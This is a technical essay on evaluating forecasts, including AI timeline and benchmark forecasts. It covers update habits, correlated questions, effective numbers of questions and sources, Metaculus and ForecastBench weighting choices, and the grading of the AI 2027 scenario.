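
The time-averaged score measures how good a source's forecast was at a typical moment, which is what matters to people who may consult it on any day. It penalises sources that don't keep their forecasts up to date. Metaculus chose it for this reason, but acknowledges that forecasters with good judgement can score badly because they had no time to update.

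A spot score compares what different sources believed on the same day, so it suits the pundit better. It gives no credit for later updates, however skilful. Metaculus has considered ranking people by their forecasts either at the end of a question's opening period, when the crowd's forecast is still hidden and nobody can copy it, or after 10% of the question's life. Its 2024 tournament for AI bots already worked similarly, with each question open for 24 hours and only a bot's final forecast counted.

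Scoring each source's first forecast lets sources choose when they are scored, and those that start late get an easier question. Scoring last forecasts has the same weakness and also rewards every source for waiting. *Improving the Measurement of the Quality of Forecasts in Prediction Tournaments* argues that a forecast's quality depends partly on how early it is made. By that standard, predicting an industry's annual sales to within 1% a year ahead is better than doing so five days before the figures come out.

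A record should also show each source's coverage, the share of the time a question was open during which the source had a forecast in place. The latecomer's coverage is 10%. Metaculus has considered using coverage as a weight. Suppose a forecaster averages +20 on 40 questions, then joins another question halfway through and scores +20 a day from then on. The time-averaged score for the new question is +10, which lowers the overall average to 19.8. Counting the new question as half a question restores the average to 20. This weighting is fair for a score such as the Peer score, which compares forecasters at the same moment. With plain Brier scores, it would reward people for joining late, when most questions are easier.

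Time-averaging is the best choice for platforms, panels and research teams that have committed to keeping their forecasts current. Most executives and commentators haven't, so a spot score is fairer to them. For example, a scorer could grade the forecast each of them held on 1 January and compare it with the Metaculus forecast on the same day.

### What revisions reveal

A source's revisions can provide evidence about its judgement before any question resolves. A source that expects to raise its forecast next month already has a reason to raise it today. Its current forecast should therefore equal the average of the forecasts it might give next month, and its past revisions shouldn't help anyone predict the next one.

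Nordhaus (1987), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, examined forecasts of the economy, energy consumption and oil prices. Successive revisions were positively correlated in 50 of 51 tests, so a rise tended to follow a rise and a cut tended to follow a cut. Nordhaus and Durlauf (1984) studied about 1,200 revisions from 1978 to 1982 and found that forecasters absorbed news slowly and seemed to dislike large, rapid changes. If news justifies moving from 40% to 70% at once, a forecaster who moves in three steps looks consistent, but the forecast stays too low until the last step.

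A long run of small cuts to a forecast with a deadline can be rational. In the ten-year tournament, the perfect forecaster starts each question at 20%. If the event hasn't happened, the right forecast is 18.4% after one year and 2.4% at the start of the last year. The small chance each year that the event happens, sending the forecast to 100%, balances these cuts. A scorer who looks only at events that haven't happened will miss those jumps.

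Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, developed a test based on how much a forecast moves. It uses two quantities:

- Movement is the sum of the squared changes in the probability.
- Uncertainty is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at 50% and 0 at 0% or 100%.

For a rational forecaster, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty. When a forecast changes from p to q, the movement minus the fall in uncertainty equals (2p − 1)(p − q). A rational forecaster's expected q is p, so the expected difference is zero.

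Before two coin tosses, the chance that both land heads is 25%, so the uncertainty is 0.25 × 0.75 = 3/16. If the first toss is tails, the chance drops to 0% and stays there, for a movement of 0.25² = 1/16. If it is heads, the chance rises to 50% and then goes to either 0% or 100%, for a total movement of 1/16 + 1/4 = 5/16. The first toss is equally likely to be heads or tails, so the average movement is 3/16, the same as the initial uncertainty. A forecaster whose forecasts regularly move more than the initial uncertainty is reacting to noise, and one whose forecasts regularly move less ends up more certain than the updates justify.

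The test is much more powerful when it pools many questions than when it uses one. For a single question that starts at 50%, Augenblick and Rabin can reject rational updating with 95% confidence only if total movement exceeds about 2.07. A source that goes from 50% to 20% and back has a movement of 0.18 with no fall in uncertainty, so it would have to make a dozen such round trips to pass that threshold. A single series can never show that a source moves too little.

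By this test, the forecasts of more than 3,000 people on nearly 300 geopolitical questions from 2011 to 2014 moved 20% more than the fall in uncertainty justified. Forecasters who moved a lot on one question tended to do so on others. The excess movement seems to conflict with Nordhaus's finding that forecasters react too slowly. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) offers a possible explanation. It found that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence, both in an experiment and in betting and financial markets. A forecaster could make both mistakes by changing a forecast too much after each minor AI announcement and too little after a real breakthrough.

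### Small, frequent updates

Atanasov and colleagues studied how updating relates to accuracy, using data from all four years of the Good Judgment Project. Their main sample was 515 people who worked alone and had updated their forecasts on at least ten of the 481 questions. They randomly split each person's questions in half, measured updating habits on one half and accuracy on the other, and repeated this with 50 different splits. This prevented a lucky run on a few questions from creating a link between updating and accuracy.

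The average forecaster made two forecasts per question, counting the first, and changed the probability by 20 percentage points per update. Dividing people at the median for frequency and size of updates gave four groups. Their Brier scores, halved here to fit the 0-to-1 scale, were:

| | Frequent updates | Infrequent updates |
|---|---|---|
| Small updates | 0.146 | 0.197 |
| Large updates | 0.187 | 0.216 |

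People who made small updates had better first forecasts, so they had less to correct. People who updated frequently started no better than others but had much better last forecasts. A scorer who grades first forecasts will therefore favour people who make small updates, and one who grades last forecasts will favour people who update frequently.

The study also counted restatements, where a person re-entered the same number. These made up 19% of the average person's forecasts. People who restated more often were slightly less accurate. The predicted Brier score was 0.175 for someone who did this 1% of the time and 0.185 for someone who did it 37% of the time. The link was weak and not statistically significant among superforecasters, so it gives no reason to penalise a source for repeating itself.

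A source can't become accurate just by making its updates smaller. When the researchers recalculated people's last forecasts as if every update had been 30% smaller, Brier scores got up to 4% worse. Making updates 20–30% larger improved them by only 0.3%. The best forecasters made small updates mostly because their initial forecasts were already good. The researchers warn that these results might not hold in subjects where large shifts are common. AI may be one of them, because a single model release can quickly change the outlook.

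### Revisions to AI timelines

Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, have published an unusually long series of revisions. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists their median dates for AGI, which they define as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved both forecasters' medians about a year and a half earlier. The table shows part of the series.

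| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | Unknown |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 (December) | 2050 (July) |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

In the full list, Kokotajlo changed his median nine times, and six of the eight changes after the first went in the same direction as the one before. Lifland made eight clear changes, and five of the seven after the first did the same. This resembles the pattern Nordhaus found, but the evidence is weak. If each change were equally likely to go in either direction, at least this many repeats would occur 14% of the time for Kokotajlo and 23% for Lifland. The two series can't be combined as independent evidence because the men influence each other.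 Kokotajlo attributed his move from 2027 to 2028 mainly to an argument that Lifland was developing with a colleague.

The earliest medians are rough conversions from other forecasts, such as a 30% chance of AGI by 2040. Median dates can also shift without any change of mind. If a source gives AGI the same chance of arriving every year, its median will move a year later for each year that AGI doesn't arrive.

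The movement test can't be used on these dates, because a date has no natural scale. A three-year shift is large for a source that was sure of the date to within a year, but small for one that was unsure to within decades. Augenblick and Rabin prove that any series of reported averages, however erratic, could be likely for a rational forecaster facing some pattern of news. Sources that publish a range as well as a date can be checked another way, since the range should narrow as the date approaches. *An Investigation into the Uncertainty Revision Process of Professional Forecasters* (Clements, Rich and Tracy, 2024) found strong evidence that professional forecasters' stated uncertainty shrinks in this way.

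A revision is meaningful only if both forecasts concern the same event and use the same kind of summary. Some newspapers reported a larger delay than the team had announced because they compared 2027, the year the team once thought most likely, with a later median. In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* made the forecasts conditional on AI developing as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowdown, which changed the event and so started a new prediction.

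The team's next revision was much larger. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in November that an AI able to replace a company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027, and gave a 35–65% chance of AGI, by the definition above, before 2028. The main reason was an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, of how much faster Anthropic was making progress. The team took it to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, and even the team's most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by then. Evidence that surprising should produce a large revision, but the size of the revision doesn't show whether the team overreacted. If the team published probabilities for the same few events with each revision, such as AGI by the end of 2027, 2030 and 2035, others could apply the movement test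 and score each forecast for the time it stood.

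## Questions whose outcomes move together

Forecasts of AGI by the end of 2027, 2030 and 2035 would receive three scores, but all three outcomes would depend largely on the pace of AI progress. The outcomes of many groups of AI questions share a cause in this way. A source that judges the pace correctly does well on the whole group, so a long list of successes may reflect only one good judgement or one lucky guess.

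Metaculus gives an example from outside AI. In 2024 it asked, for each of 15 countries, whether the country would confirm infections with a particular type of mpox before 2025. If mpox spread, many of the answers would be Yes, and if it stayed contained, most would be No. If the outcomes were perfectly correlated, the 15 questions would measure forecasting skill no better than one question. In practice they measure it somewhat better, because a forecaster still has to judge which countries are most exposed.

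### The effective number of questions

The effective number of questions is how many independent questions would measure a source's average score as precisely as the correlated ones do. Suppose there are m questions, the scores on them all vary by the same amount, and every pair of scores has a correlation of r. The variance of the average score is then 1 + (m − 1)r times what it would be with independent questions, so

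effective number = m / (1 + (m − 1)r)

If the 15 mpox questions have a correlation of 0.6, they count as 15 / (1 + 14 × 0.6), or about 1.6 questions.

| Correlation | 5 questions | 15 questions | 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 15 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 6.3 | 9.2 |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 2.9 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If r is the correlation between outcomes, the effective number of questions can never exceed 1/r, however many someone adds. Even a correlation of 0.1, which would be hard to notice, makes 100 questions equivalent to about nine independent ones.

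The r in the formula is the correlation between scores, which depends on the forecasts as well as the outcomes. If two questions tend to resolve the same way, a source that says 80% on both will tend to score well on both or badly on both. A source that says 80% on one and 20% on the other will usually score well on one and badly on the other, so good luck on one question tends to offset bad luck on the other.

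The effect of correlated outcomes on a comparison between two sources depends on whether one source gives higher probabilities throughout. In AI forecasting, one source often does. Epoch AI found that people who expected AI to outperform human workers at every task before 2030 also tended to forecast higher benchmark scores for the end of 2025. The correlation therefore has its full effect on comparisons between optimists and sceptics about AI.

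### Precision and balance

Correlated questions make a record look more precise than it is, but they don't push the average score up or down. An unbalanced choice of questions does change the average, because it changes what the record measures.

Suppose a source has an expected Brier score of 0.10 on questions about AI benchmarks and 0.30 on questions about AI's economic effects. Its expected average is 0.15 on a set of 15 benchmark questions and 5 economic ones, but 0.20 on a set with equal numbers of each. Asking ten times as many questions in the original 3-to-1 ratio would give a more precise estimate of the expected average, which would still be 0.15.

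Giving correlated questions less weight changes the mix of subjects in a record as well as the precision of the score. If a scorer does this to the 15 benchmark questions, benchmarks become a smaller part of the record. This suits a reader who wants to know about general forecasting skill, but not one who only cares about benchmarks. It is better to decide first which subjects a record should cover and in what proportions, and then work out how precise the result is.

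Even when questions have equal weight, some can affect the average score more than others. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) imagine 50 questions about events with a 50% chance and 50 about events with a 5% chance. A source that knows only these base rates gets an average Brier score of 0.149. Predicting all the 5% events perfectly would improve the average to 0.125. Forecasting the 50% events a little better, with a score of 0.15 on them instead of 0.25, would improve it to about 0.10. An average Brier score therefore gives little credit for skill with rare events, which include many of the most important AI risks.

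### Clustered standard errors

A standard error measures how far an average is likely to be from the value that a very large sample would give. The usual formula, the standard deviation of the scores divided by the square root of the number of questions, is right only if the questions are independent.

To calculate a clustered standard error, a scorer first groups questions that share a cause. The scorer then adds up the deviations from the overall average score within each group, and calculates the error from the variation in these totals. Deviations in the same direction add up and make the standard error larger, while those in opposite directions mostly cancel. The scorer has to decide which questions belong together, but doesn't have to guess how strongly they are correlated.

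Suppose source A and source B both answer five questions on each of four subjects:

| Subject | A's lead on each question (Brier score) |
|---|---|
| Coding benchmarks | 0.12 |
| Mathematics benchmarks | 0.08 |
| AI company revenue | 0.04 |
| Employment | −0.04 |

A's average lead is 0.05. Clustering by subject gives a standard error of 0.034, so the lead is only 1.5 standard errors from zero and could easily be luck. Treating the 20 questions as independent would reduce the standard error to 0.014 and make the lead look conclusive, at 3.7 standard errors from zero.

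The AI Digest survey of forecasts for 2025 shows the same effect in real data. Participants could give a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. Epoch AI's figures cover 906 valid ranges on seven questions, and 77.5% of the ranges contained the answer. Treating the ranges as independent gives a standard error of 1.4 percentage points. But the share varied from 58% on the question about AI revenue to 87% on one about a coding benchmark, and treating each question as a cluster gives a standard error of about 4 points. The 906 ranges are therefore about as informative as 100 independent ones, even though the correlation between two people's results on the same question is only about 0.06.

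Clustering works only if there are enough clusters and they are independent. In the example of A and B, three of the four subjects depend partly on the pace of AI progress, so even the larger standard error is too small. If a single cause drives every question, there is only one cluster, and no formula can estimate the error from it.

### Metaculus's question weights

Metaculus handles correlation by giving each question a weight. It proposed these rules in September 2024 for a tournament between AI forecasting bots:

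- A question has a weight of 1 the first time Metaculus asks it, ½ the second time, ⅓ the third time, and so on.
- In a group of N logically linked questions, such as whether a number will exceed 0, 1 or 2, each question has a weight of log₂(N + 1)/(N + 1).
- For questions that are similar without being repeated or logically linked, the organisers use their judgement.

About 40% of the tournament's questions had a weight of 1, and the rest had weights between 0.4 and 0.6.

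A group's total weight serves as its effective number of questions, so the earlier formula gives the correlation that the weights imply. The last column of the next table shows the actual effective number in a simple case, where the thresholds divide the possible results into equally likely ranges and one of the two sources compared gives a probability that is higher than the other's by the same amount at every threshold.

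| Linked questions | Weight of each | Total weight | Implied correlation | Effective number for evenly spaced thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.53 | 1.06 | 0.89 | 1.33 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 0.50 | 1.51 |
| 6 | 0.40 | 2.41 | 0.30 | 1.74 |
| 64 | 0.09 | 5.93 | 0.16 | 2.1 |

The correlation the formula implies falls steeply as the group grows, but the average correlation between evenly spaced thresholds stays close to 0.5 for any group size. So the formula gives about the right weight to three thresholds, too little to two, and too much to large groups. The largest group in Metaculus's tournament had six questions, so the errors were modest. A scorer who used the formula for 64 thresholds on the same AI benchmark would give them nearly three times too much weight.

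Metaculus uses the teams in a basketball championship as its example of a group of 64 questions. A total weight of about six is easier to defend for this group. Because only one team can win, a source's probabilities for the teams should add up to 100%. They can't all be too high, so a single error doesn't repeat across the group as it can with thresholds.

The weights for repeated questions imply a lower correlation. Three rounds of the same question have a total weight of 1.83, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.32. Metaculus reduces these weights partly because forecasts from the first round are visible by the time it asks the question again, so a bot can do well by copying them.

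The weights changed the rankings considerably. On 22 September 2024, mf-bot-1, a bot Metaculus had built from GPT-4o and a news search, ranked 13th among the bots when all questions counted equally and 6th with the weights. It had done very badly on three questions about geomagnetic storms, which the weights counted as one and a half questions in total. RyansAGI, a bot by a Metaculus employee, fell from 18th to 36th, although it had forecast on more than 100 questions.

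Metaculus argues that the weights reduce noise. The changes in rank show that the ranking was sensitive to the weights, but not that the weighted ranking was more accurate. To test that, someone could check which ranking better predicted the bots' results in the next tournament.

Metaculus acknowledges that the degree of correlation is often subjective, that reasonable people may choose different weights, and that it knows of no fully objective method. For the next tournament, it planned to assign each question's weight when the question opened. This would prevent anyone from seeing the results and then choosing weights that favour a particular bot.

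The weights also affect how confident Metaculus can be that one forecaster is better than another, because it calculates standard errors as if the number of questions were the sum of their weights. For a bot that answered every question the professional forecasters did, the weights summed to 47. The bot with the best average against the professionals led them, but the 95% confidence interval for its lead ran from −14 to 28 points, so it may well have been worse than they were. No bot was significantly better than the professionals, and eight were significantly worse.

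### One question at several horizons

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) has two main types of question. Market questions come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, and each requires one forecast. Dataset questions come from regularly updated statistics, such as share prices, and each requires up to eight forecasts, for dates 7, 30, 90 and 180 days and 1, 3, 5 and 10 years ahead. ForecastBench scores the forecast for each date separately. When Karger and colleagues compared people with AI systems on 200 questions, using only the four shorter horizons, they had 498 scored forecasts.

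AI systems also answered questions about pairs of events. For a pair of dataset questions, a system gave probabilities for all four combinations of Yes and No at all eight horizons, or 32 forecasts. ForecastBench (2025), a presentation by the project's team, puts the total at about 11,250 forecasts for each set of 1,000 questions.

Forecasts at different horizons overlap because a jump in a share price next week also affects whether the price is higher in a month or a year. If the price moves randomly, with rises and falls equally likely, it is on the same side of its starting point after 90 and 180 days three times out of four, so the two outcomes have a correlation of 0.5. If a source leans equally towards a rise at all eight horizons, its eight forecasts carry about as much information as three independent ones.

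Karger and colleagues acknowledge that their statistical tests treat questions as independent and may therefore overstate confidence in the results. They are partly reassured by the variety of their sources and subjects. That variety is a reasonable answer for questions about different subjects, but it doesn't address the same question asked at several horizons.

They also point out that correlation can help when comparing two AI systems. If both systems do worse on the same questions, their scores rise and fall together, which makes a small but steady lead easy to detect. A test of the difference between their scores is then much more precise than their separate margins of error would suggest.

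ForecastBench limits the influence of the repeated horizons by averaging each type of question separately and giving the two averages equal weight. This affected the first results. In the 2024 comparison, the median forecast of the general public narrowly beat the best AI system, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Giving every forecast equal weight would have reversed their order:

| | Dataset questions (422 forecasts) | Market questions (76 forecasts) | Average by type | Average by forecast |
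|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.118 | 0.074 | 0.096 | 0.111 |
| General public | 0.153 | 0.089 | 0.121 | 0.143 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.138 | 0.107 | 0.122 | 0.133 |

ForecastBench has kept the equal weighting of market and dataset questions. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, notes that by August 2026 the superforecasters' 57 resolved market questions counted as much as 521 dataset questions. The superforecasters answered 200 questions in all, so the 521 must count each horizon separately. Each market question therefore had about nine times the weight of a dataset forecast, which is more than repetition alone can justify. The superforecasters made their forecasts in July 2024, so only the first five horizons had passed. Even if a question's outcomes at those horizons were perfectly correlated, a market question should count only five times as much as a dataset forecast.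 The rest of the difference arises because the two types have equal total weight, although only 57 market questions had resolved, against about 104 dataset questions.

A neater method would first average each dataset question's scores across its horizons, so that a question doesn't count more just because more of its dates have passed. Scores for each horizon are still worth publishing separately, since a source may forecast the next month well but the next decade poorly.

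ForecastBench also adjusts scores for difficulty. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger explain in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that forecasters are penalized less for errors on hard questions and get less credit for successes on easy ones. This lets ForecastBench compare forecasters who answered different questions. It also removes the part of a common surprise that hurt everyone equally, but not the advantage of forecasters who happened to lean in the right direction.

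The argument over whether AI has caught up with superforecasters is now partly about the balance between dataset and market questions. ForecastBench's preliminary leaderboard covers only dataset questions. In April 2026, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* objected to using that leaderboard as evidence of parity, because superforecasters still ranked first when market questions were included. Good Judgment has an interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' services, but it was right that the choice of questions determined who was ahead. By August, according to Dominus, an AI system had also passed the superforecasters on market questions.

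### Grading *AI 2027*

The grading of *AI 2027* shows how much the balance of predictions can affect a score, even when nobody disputes the data. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo got 75% of the predicted pace by averaging individual predictions and 58–66% by averaging by category. They chose about 65%, from the category range, as their headline figure. The two averages differ mainly because seven of the 15 quantitative predictions were about compute, the processing power used to develop and run AI.

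Progress on compute mostly matched the predicted pace. If the seven compute predictions averaged exactly 100% of that pace, the other eight must have averaged about 53% for the overall mean to be 75%. A weighted mean could therefore be anywhere from about 53% to 100%, depending on how much weight compute gets.

The other results were mixed:

- On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, the best score was supposed to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It reached 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted rise.
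- OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.
- OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months after leading companies did so in the scenario.
- The length of coding tasks that AI could complete grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the team's forecasting model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve the team originally published, which contained an error.

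The result for coding tasks shows that choosing what to compare a measurement with can matter as much as choosing the weights.

The choice of average also affects the future dates that the grading implies. In the scenario, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated that at 65% of the predicted pace, this would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. The same calculation at 75% gives roughly August 2027 to the end of 2028. They expected growth in compute and research staff to slow, so they moved their estimate to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

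Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred the average by category because they considered compute less central to the pace of AI progress. Most of their uncertainty about timelines concerned how capable AI would become with a given amount of compute, and they could measure capabilities directly. This reasoning is sound for their purpose of adjusting their forecast of when AI would automate research. If AI companies have all the compute the scenario projected and their systems are still behind schedule, giving compute more weight would hide the delay.

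That reason is weaker for anyone grading the scenario as a forecast. The compute predictions could have been wrong and mostly weren't, so they deserve credit. Correlation is a separate reason to reduce their weight, and it applies to either purpose. Spending by the same few companies drives most measures of compute, and seven predictions with a correlation of 0.6 count as only about 1.5 independent ones.

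Averaging by category is partly arbitrary too, because someone has to draw the boundaries. The result depends on whether revenue and valuation count as one category or two. Lifland and Kokotajlo also explained their choice after the results were in. The lower figure made their scenario look less accurate, but it fit the later dates they both favoured by then.

In July 2026 they reported that a preliminary analysis of more data put the pace at about 75%. This matches February's average over individual predictions, but the revision uses newer data, so the match doesn't show that weighting every prediction equally was right in February.

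### What 18 months of fast progress can show

On Todd's scorecard for the 18 months before October 2026, superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Someone who expected the leaders' six-month predictions to come true in six to 18 months would have done well.

Most forecasters guessed too low on at least six measures. Besides FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro and the solution of a Millennium problem, they underestimated how soon AI would handle longer tasks. Most expected AI to reach a three-hour time horizon by the end of 2026, meaning it could complete 80% of the tasks that take a skilled person three hours. It reached that in April. They expected people to use AI for 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the figure was 5.7%. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic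 to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it reached $100 billion by July.

These six misses amount to far fewer than six independent pieces of evidence. The four about capabilities all reflect a trend that sped up in 2024 and stayed fast. Revenue and use at work also depend on things like prices and customers' habits, but better AI increases both. If the correlation between the measures is 0.6, the six count as 1.5 independent pieces, and if it is 0.3, they count as 2.4.

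Counting them as six independent successes would make someone far too confident in the optimists. Suppose someone initially gives a 50% chance that the optimists have real insight and are right about AI's direction 80% of the time, and a 50% chance that they are guessing and are right half the time. One success raises the chance of real insight to 62%, while six independent successes would raise it to 94%. The evidence from these 18 months probably supports a figure closer to 62%.

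Economic forecasts provide some evidence separate from benchmarks. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now. A source that exaggerated everything about AI would have scored well on benchmarks but wrongly predicted large economic effects. Todd's forecast of $225 billion in AI revenue by the end of 2026 may turn out to be too high.

A source's reasoning can also be a common cause. Todd had underestimated how quickly steady progress can raise a low benchmark score. A rise from 2% to 4% represents as much progress as one from 10% to 20%. Someone who makes this mistake will make it on every benchmark with a low starting score. It still counts as one mistake, but unlike bad luck about the trend, it is evidence about the forecaster's skill. Todd says that correcting this mistake and the misjudgement of the trend improved the forecasts made after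 the end of 2025.

Epoch AI's review of the AI Digest survey gives a more mixed picture. The survey had 421 participants, and their median forecasts for the end of 2025 missed in both directions:

| Measure | Median forecast | Actual result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 62% | 82% |
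| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who named technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.625% |

Of the forecasts for the five benchmarks, two were nearly exact, two were too low and one was too high. If the pace of AI progress alone had decided these results, the misses should have been in the same direction, so each benchmark must also have had causes of its own. Forecast errors don't have to be strongly correlated even when benchmark scores are, because all the scores can rise together as expected while the errors differ from one benchmark to the next.

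A single event can affect several benchmarks at once. When OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024, the best score on FrontierMath rose from 2% to about 24%, and the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 55% to about 72%. People who answered the survey just before the announcement were in effect making a different forecast from those who answered just after it. The median forecast for FrontierMath was well below the eventual result before the announcement and somewhat above it afterwards.

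Epoch AI also compared participants who expected AI to outperform human workers at every task by 2030 with those who expected this later. The second group scored slightly better on the five benchmarks, but a gap at least that large would arise by chance 39% of the time if the groups were equally good. Even a significant difference would have been weaker evidence than the test suggested, because the test treated each participant as a separate observation although everyone answered the same five questions about the same year. Surveying ten times as many people would give a more precise estimate of the gap for 2025, but it wouldn't show whether the gap would recur in a year when AI progressed more slowly.

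Scorers can get more independent evidence by scoring forecasts across several periods in which AI progressed at different speeds. They can also ask conditional questions, such as how much revenue AI companies will have if the best FrontierMath score is above a given level. Scoring these only when the condition is met separates judgement about the economy from judgement about the pace of AI.

### Contests that reward one big bet

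When questions share a cause, a contest with a prize for the best score can reward forecasters for overstating their confidence. Paleka and colleagues show this with a set of coins. A hidden fair coin toss decides whether every coin has a two-thirds or a one-third chance of landing heads. Before the hidden toss, the honest forecast for each coin is 50%. The table shows the expected log score per coin.

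| Forecast for every coin | If the coins favour heads | If the coins favour tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 67% heads | −0.64 | −0.87 | −0.75 |
| 50% heads | −0.69 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| 33% heads | −0.87 | −0.64 | −0.75 |

Because the log score is proper, the honest forecaster has the highest expected score. With enough coins, though, the honest forecaster almost always finishes second, and each of the other two wins about half the time. In an AI contest, the hidden toss could be whether progress speeds up or slows down, and a forecaster would have a better chance of winning by picking one and answering every question accordingly.

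The winner of a 2022 forecasting contest, whom Paleka and colleagues quote, deliberately structured the answers "to maximize my probability of winning" and tried to avoid making the same predictions as many competitors, since sharing a correct bet with them would make first place less likely. According to Paleka and colleagues, Nuño Sempere and Alex Lawsen showed in 2021 that contests can reward distorted forecasts even when the outcomes are independent. The problem is worse when outcomes share a cause, because a single correct guess about that cause can improve dozens of answers.

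Even if nobody tries to game a leaderboard, the AI system that finishes first among hundreds may be the one that leaned furthest in the direction events took, and its score will then overstate its skill. Paleka and colleagues say it is unclear whether AI forecasters lean one way across related questions in practice, because their answers to those questions are often inconsistent.

Question weights reduce the rewards for such a bet only if unrelated questions make up enough of the contest. It is more reliable to test forecasters over several separate periods, as Paleka and colleagues recommend, with forecasts made at different times so that no single event affects them all. In the coin example, someone who bets on the hidden toss in each of three equally long periods can expect to beat the honest forecaster overall only by guessing right all three times, a one-in-eight chance. But if 100 people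 guess at random, about 12 will do so, so even after three periods a particular winner may just have been lucky. Organisers can remove the incentive to gamble by paying contestants in proportion to their scores instead of rewarding only the top few.

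## How much several dependent sources can tell you

When several sources answer the same AI question and tend to make the same mistakes, each extra source adds less information than it seems to. Error correlation measures how much two sources tend to be wrong in the same direction on the same questions. A source's error is its forecast minus the outcome, so a 70% forecast has an error of −0.3 if the event happens and +0.7 if it doesn't. For a predicted date, the error is measured in months or years.

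### The effective number of sources

Suppose n equally good sources forecast the same thing. Their errors average zero in the long run, each source's errors have a variance of s², and every pair of sources has an error correlation of r. The variance of the sum of their errors is ns² plus rs² for each of the n(n − 1) ways of pairing one source with another. Taking the average divides this by n²:

variance of the average error = s²(1 + (n − 1)r) / n

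The average of k independent sources has a variance of s²/k. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent sources that would do as well:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

This is the formula for correlated questions, with sources in place of questions, and it has the same ceiling of 1/r. The variance also equals s²(r + (1 − r)/n). The ceiling exists because adding sources shrinks the (1 − r)/n term but leaves rs² unchanged.

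Suppose each source's predicted date for an AI milestone is typically off by 12 months. The table gives the typical error, in months, of the average of several such dates.

| Error correlation | 1 source | 4 sources | 25 sources | Unlimited sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 6.0 | 2.4 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 12.0 | 7.9 | 6.3 | 6.0 |
| 0.64 | 12.0 | 10.3 | 9.7 | 9.6 |

Once the correlation passes 0.5, two independent sources are worth more than any number of correlated ones.

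The formula has several origins. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) traces it to a 1965 work by the survey statistician Leslie Kish.

*Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources* (Winkler, 1981) presents a model that allows for dependence between forecasts and finds that the combined forecast is very sensitive to it. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) works out how many independent sources a group of dependent ones is equivalent to, and describes the upper limits as "remarkably low". *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?* (Morrison and Schmittlein, 1991) calls the result surprising, because an extra correlated expert usually adds very little. Real sources differ in quality and some pairs are more alike than others, so the formula for the equivalent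 number is often only an approximation. *Methods for Combining Experts' Probability Assessments* (Jacobs, 1995) shows that this number can sometimes be calculated exactly and sometimes only bounded.

A large panel can look more reliable than it is because averaging removes random noise much faster than shared bias. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) gives the example of twelve evaluators whose biases have a correlation of 0.9. Averaging their verdicts cuts the noise to 29% of a single evaluator's, but it reduces the bias only about as much as averaging 1.1 independent evaluators would. Their joint verdict would barely change if they repeated the exercise, even though it would be almost as biased as a single evaluator's.

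In *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities*, Kahn (2004) derived the same formula for the information in a group's probability forecasts. Suppose an event has a prior probability of 50%, and two well-calibrated experts say 70% and 80%. The combined forecast should be 90% if their evidence is independent, but only 76% if their correlation is 0.95, because the second expert then mostly knows the same things as the first.

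### When everyone has the same evidence

Shared evidence limits how much a group can tell you, even if its members think independently. Under Condorcet's jury theorem, the chance that the majority is right approaches 100% as the jury grows, provided that each juror is more likely to be right than wrong and that their errors are independent. Dietrich and List (2004) argue in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* that real juries and many expert panels don't meet the independence condition. If the wind blows an innocent person's hair to a crime scene, the hair misleads every juror. If you knew that a defendant was guilty and saw ten jurors vote to acquit, you would expect the eleventh to do the same.

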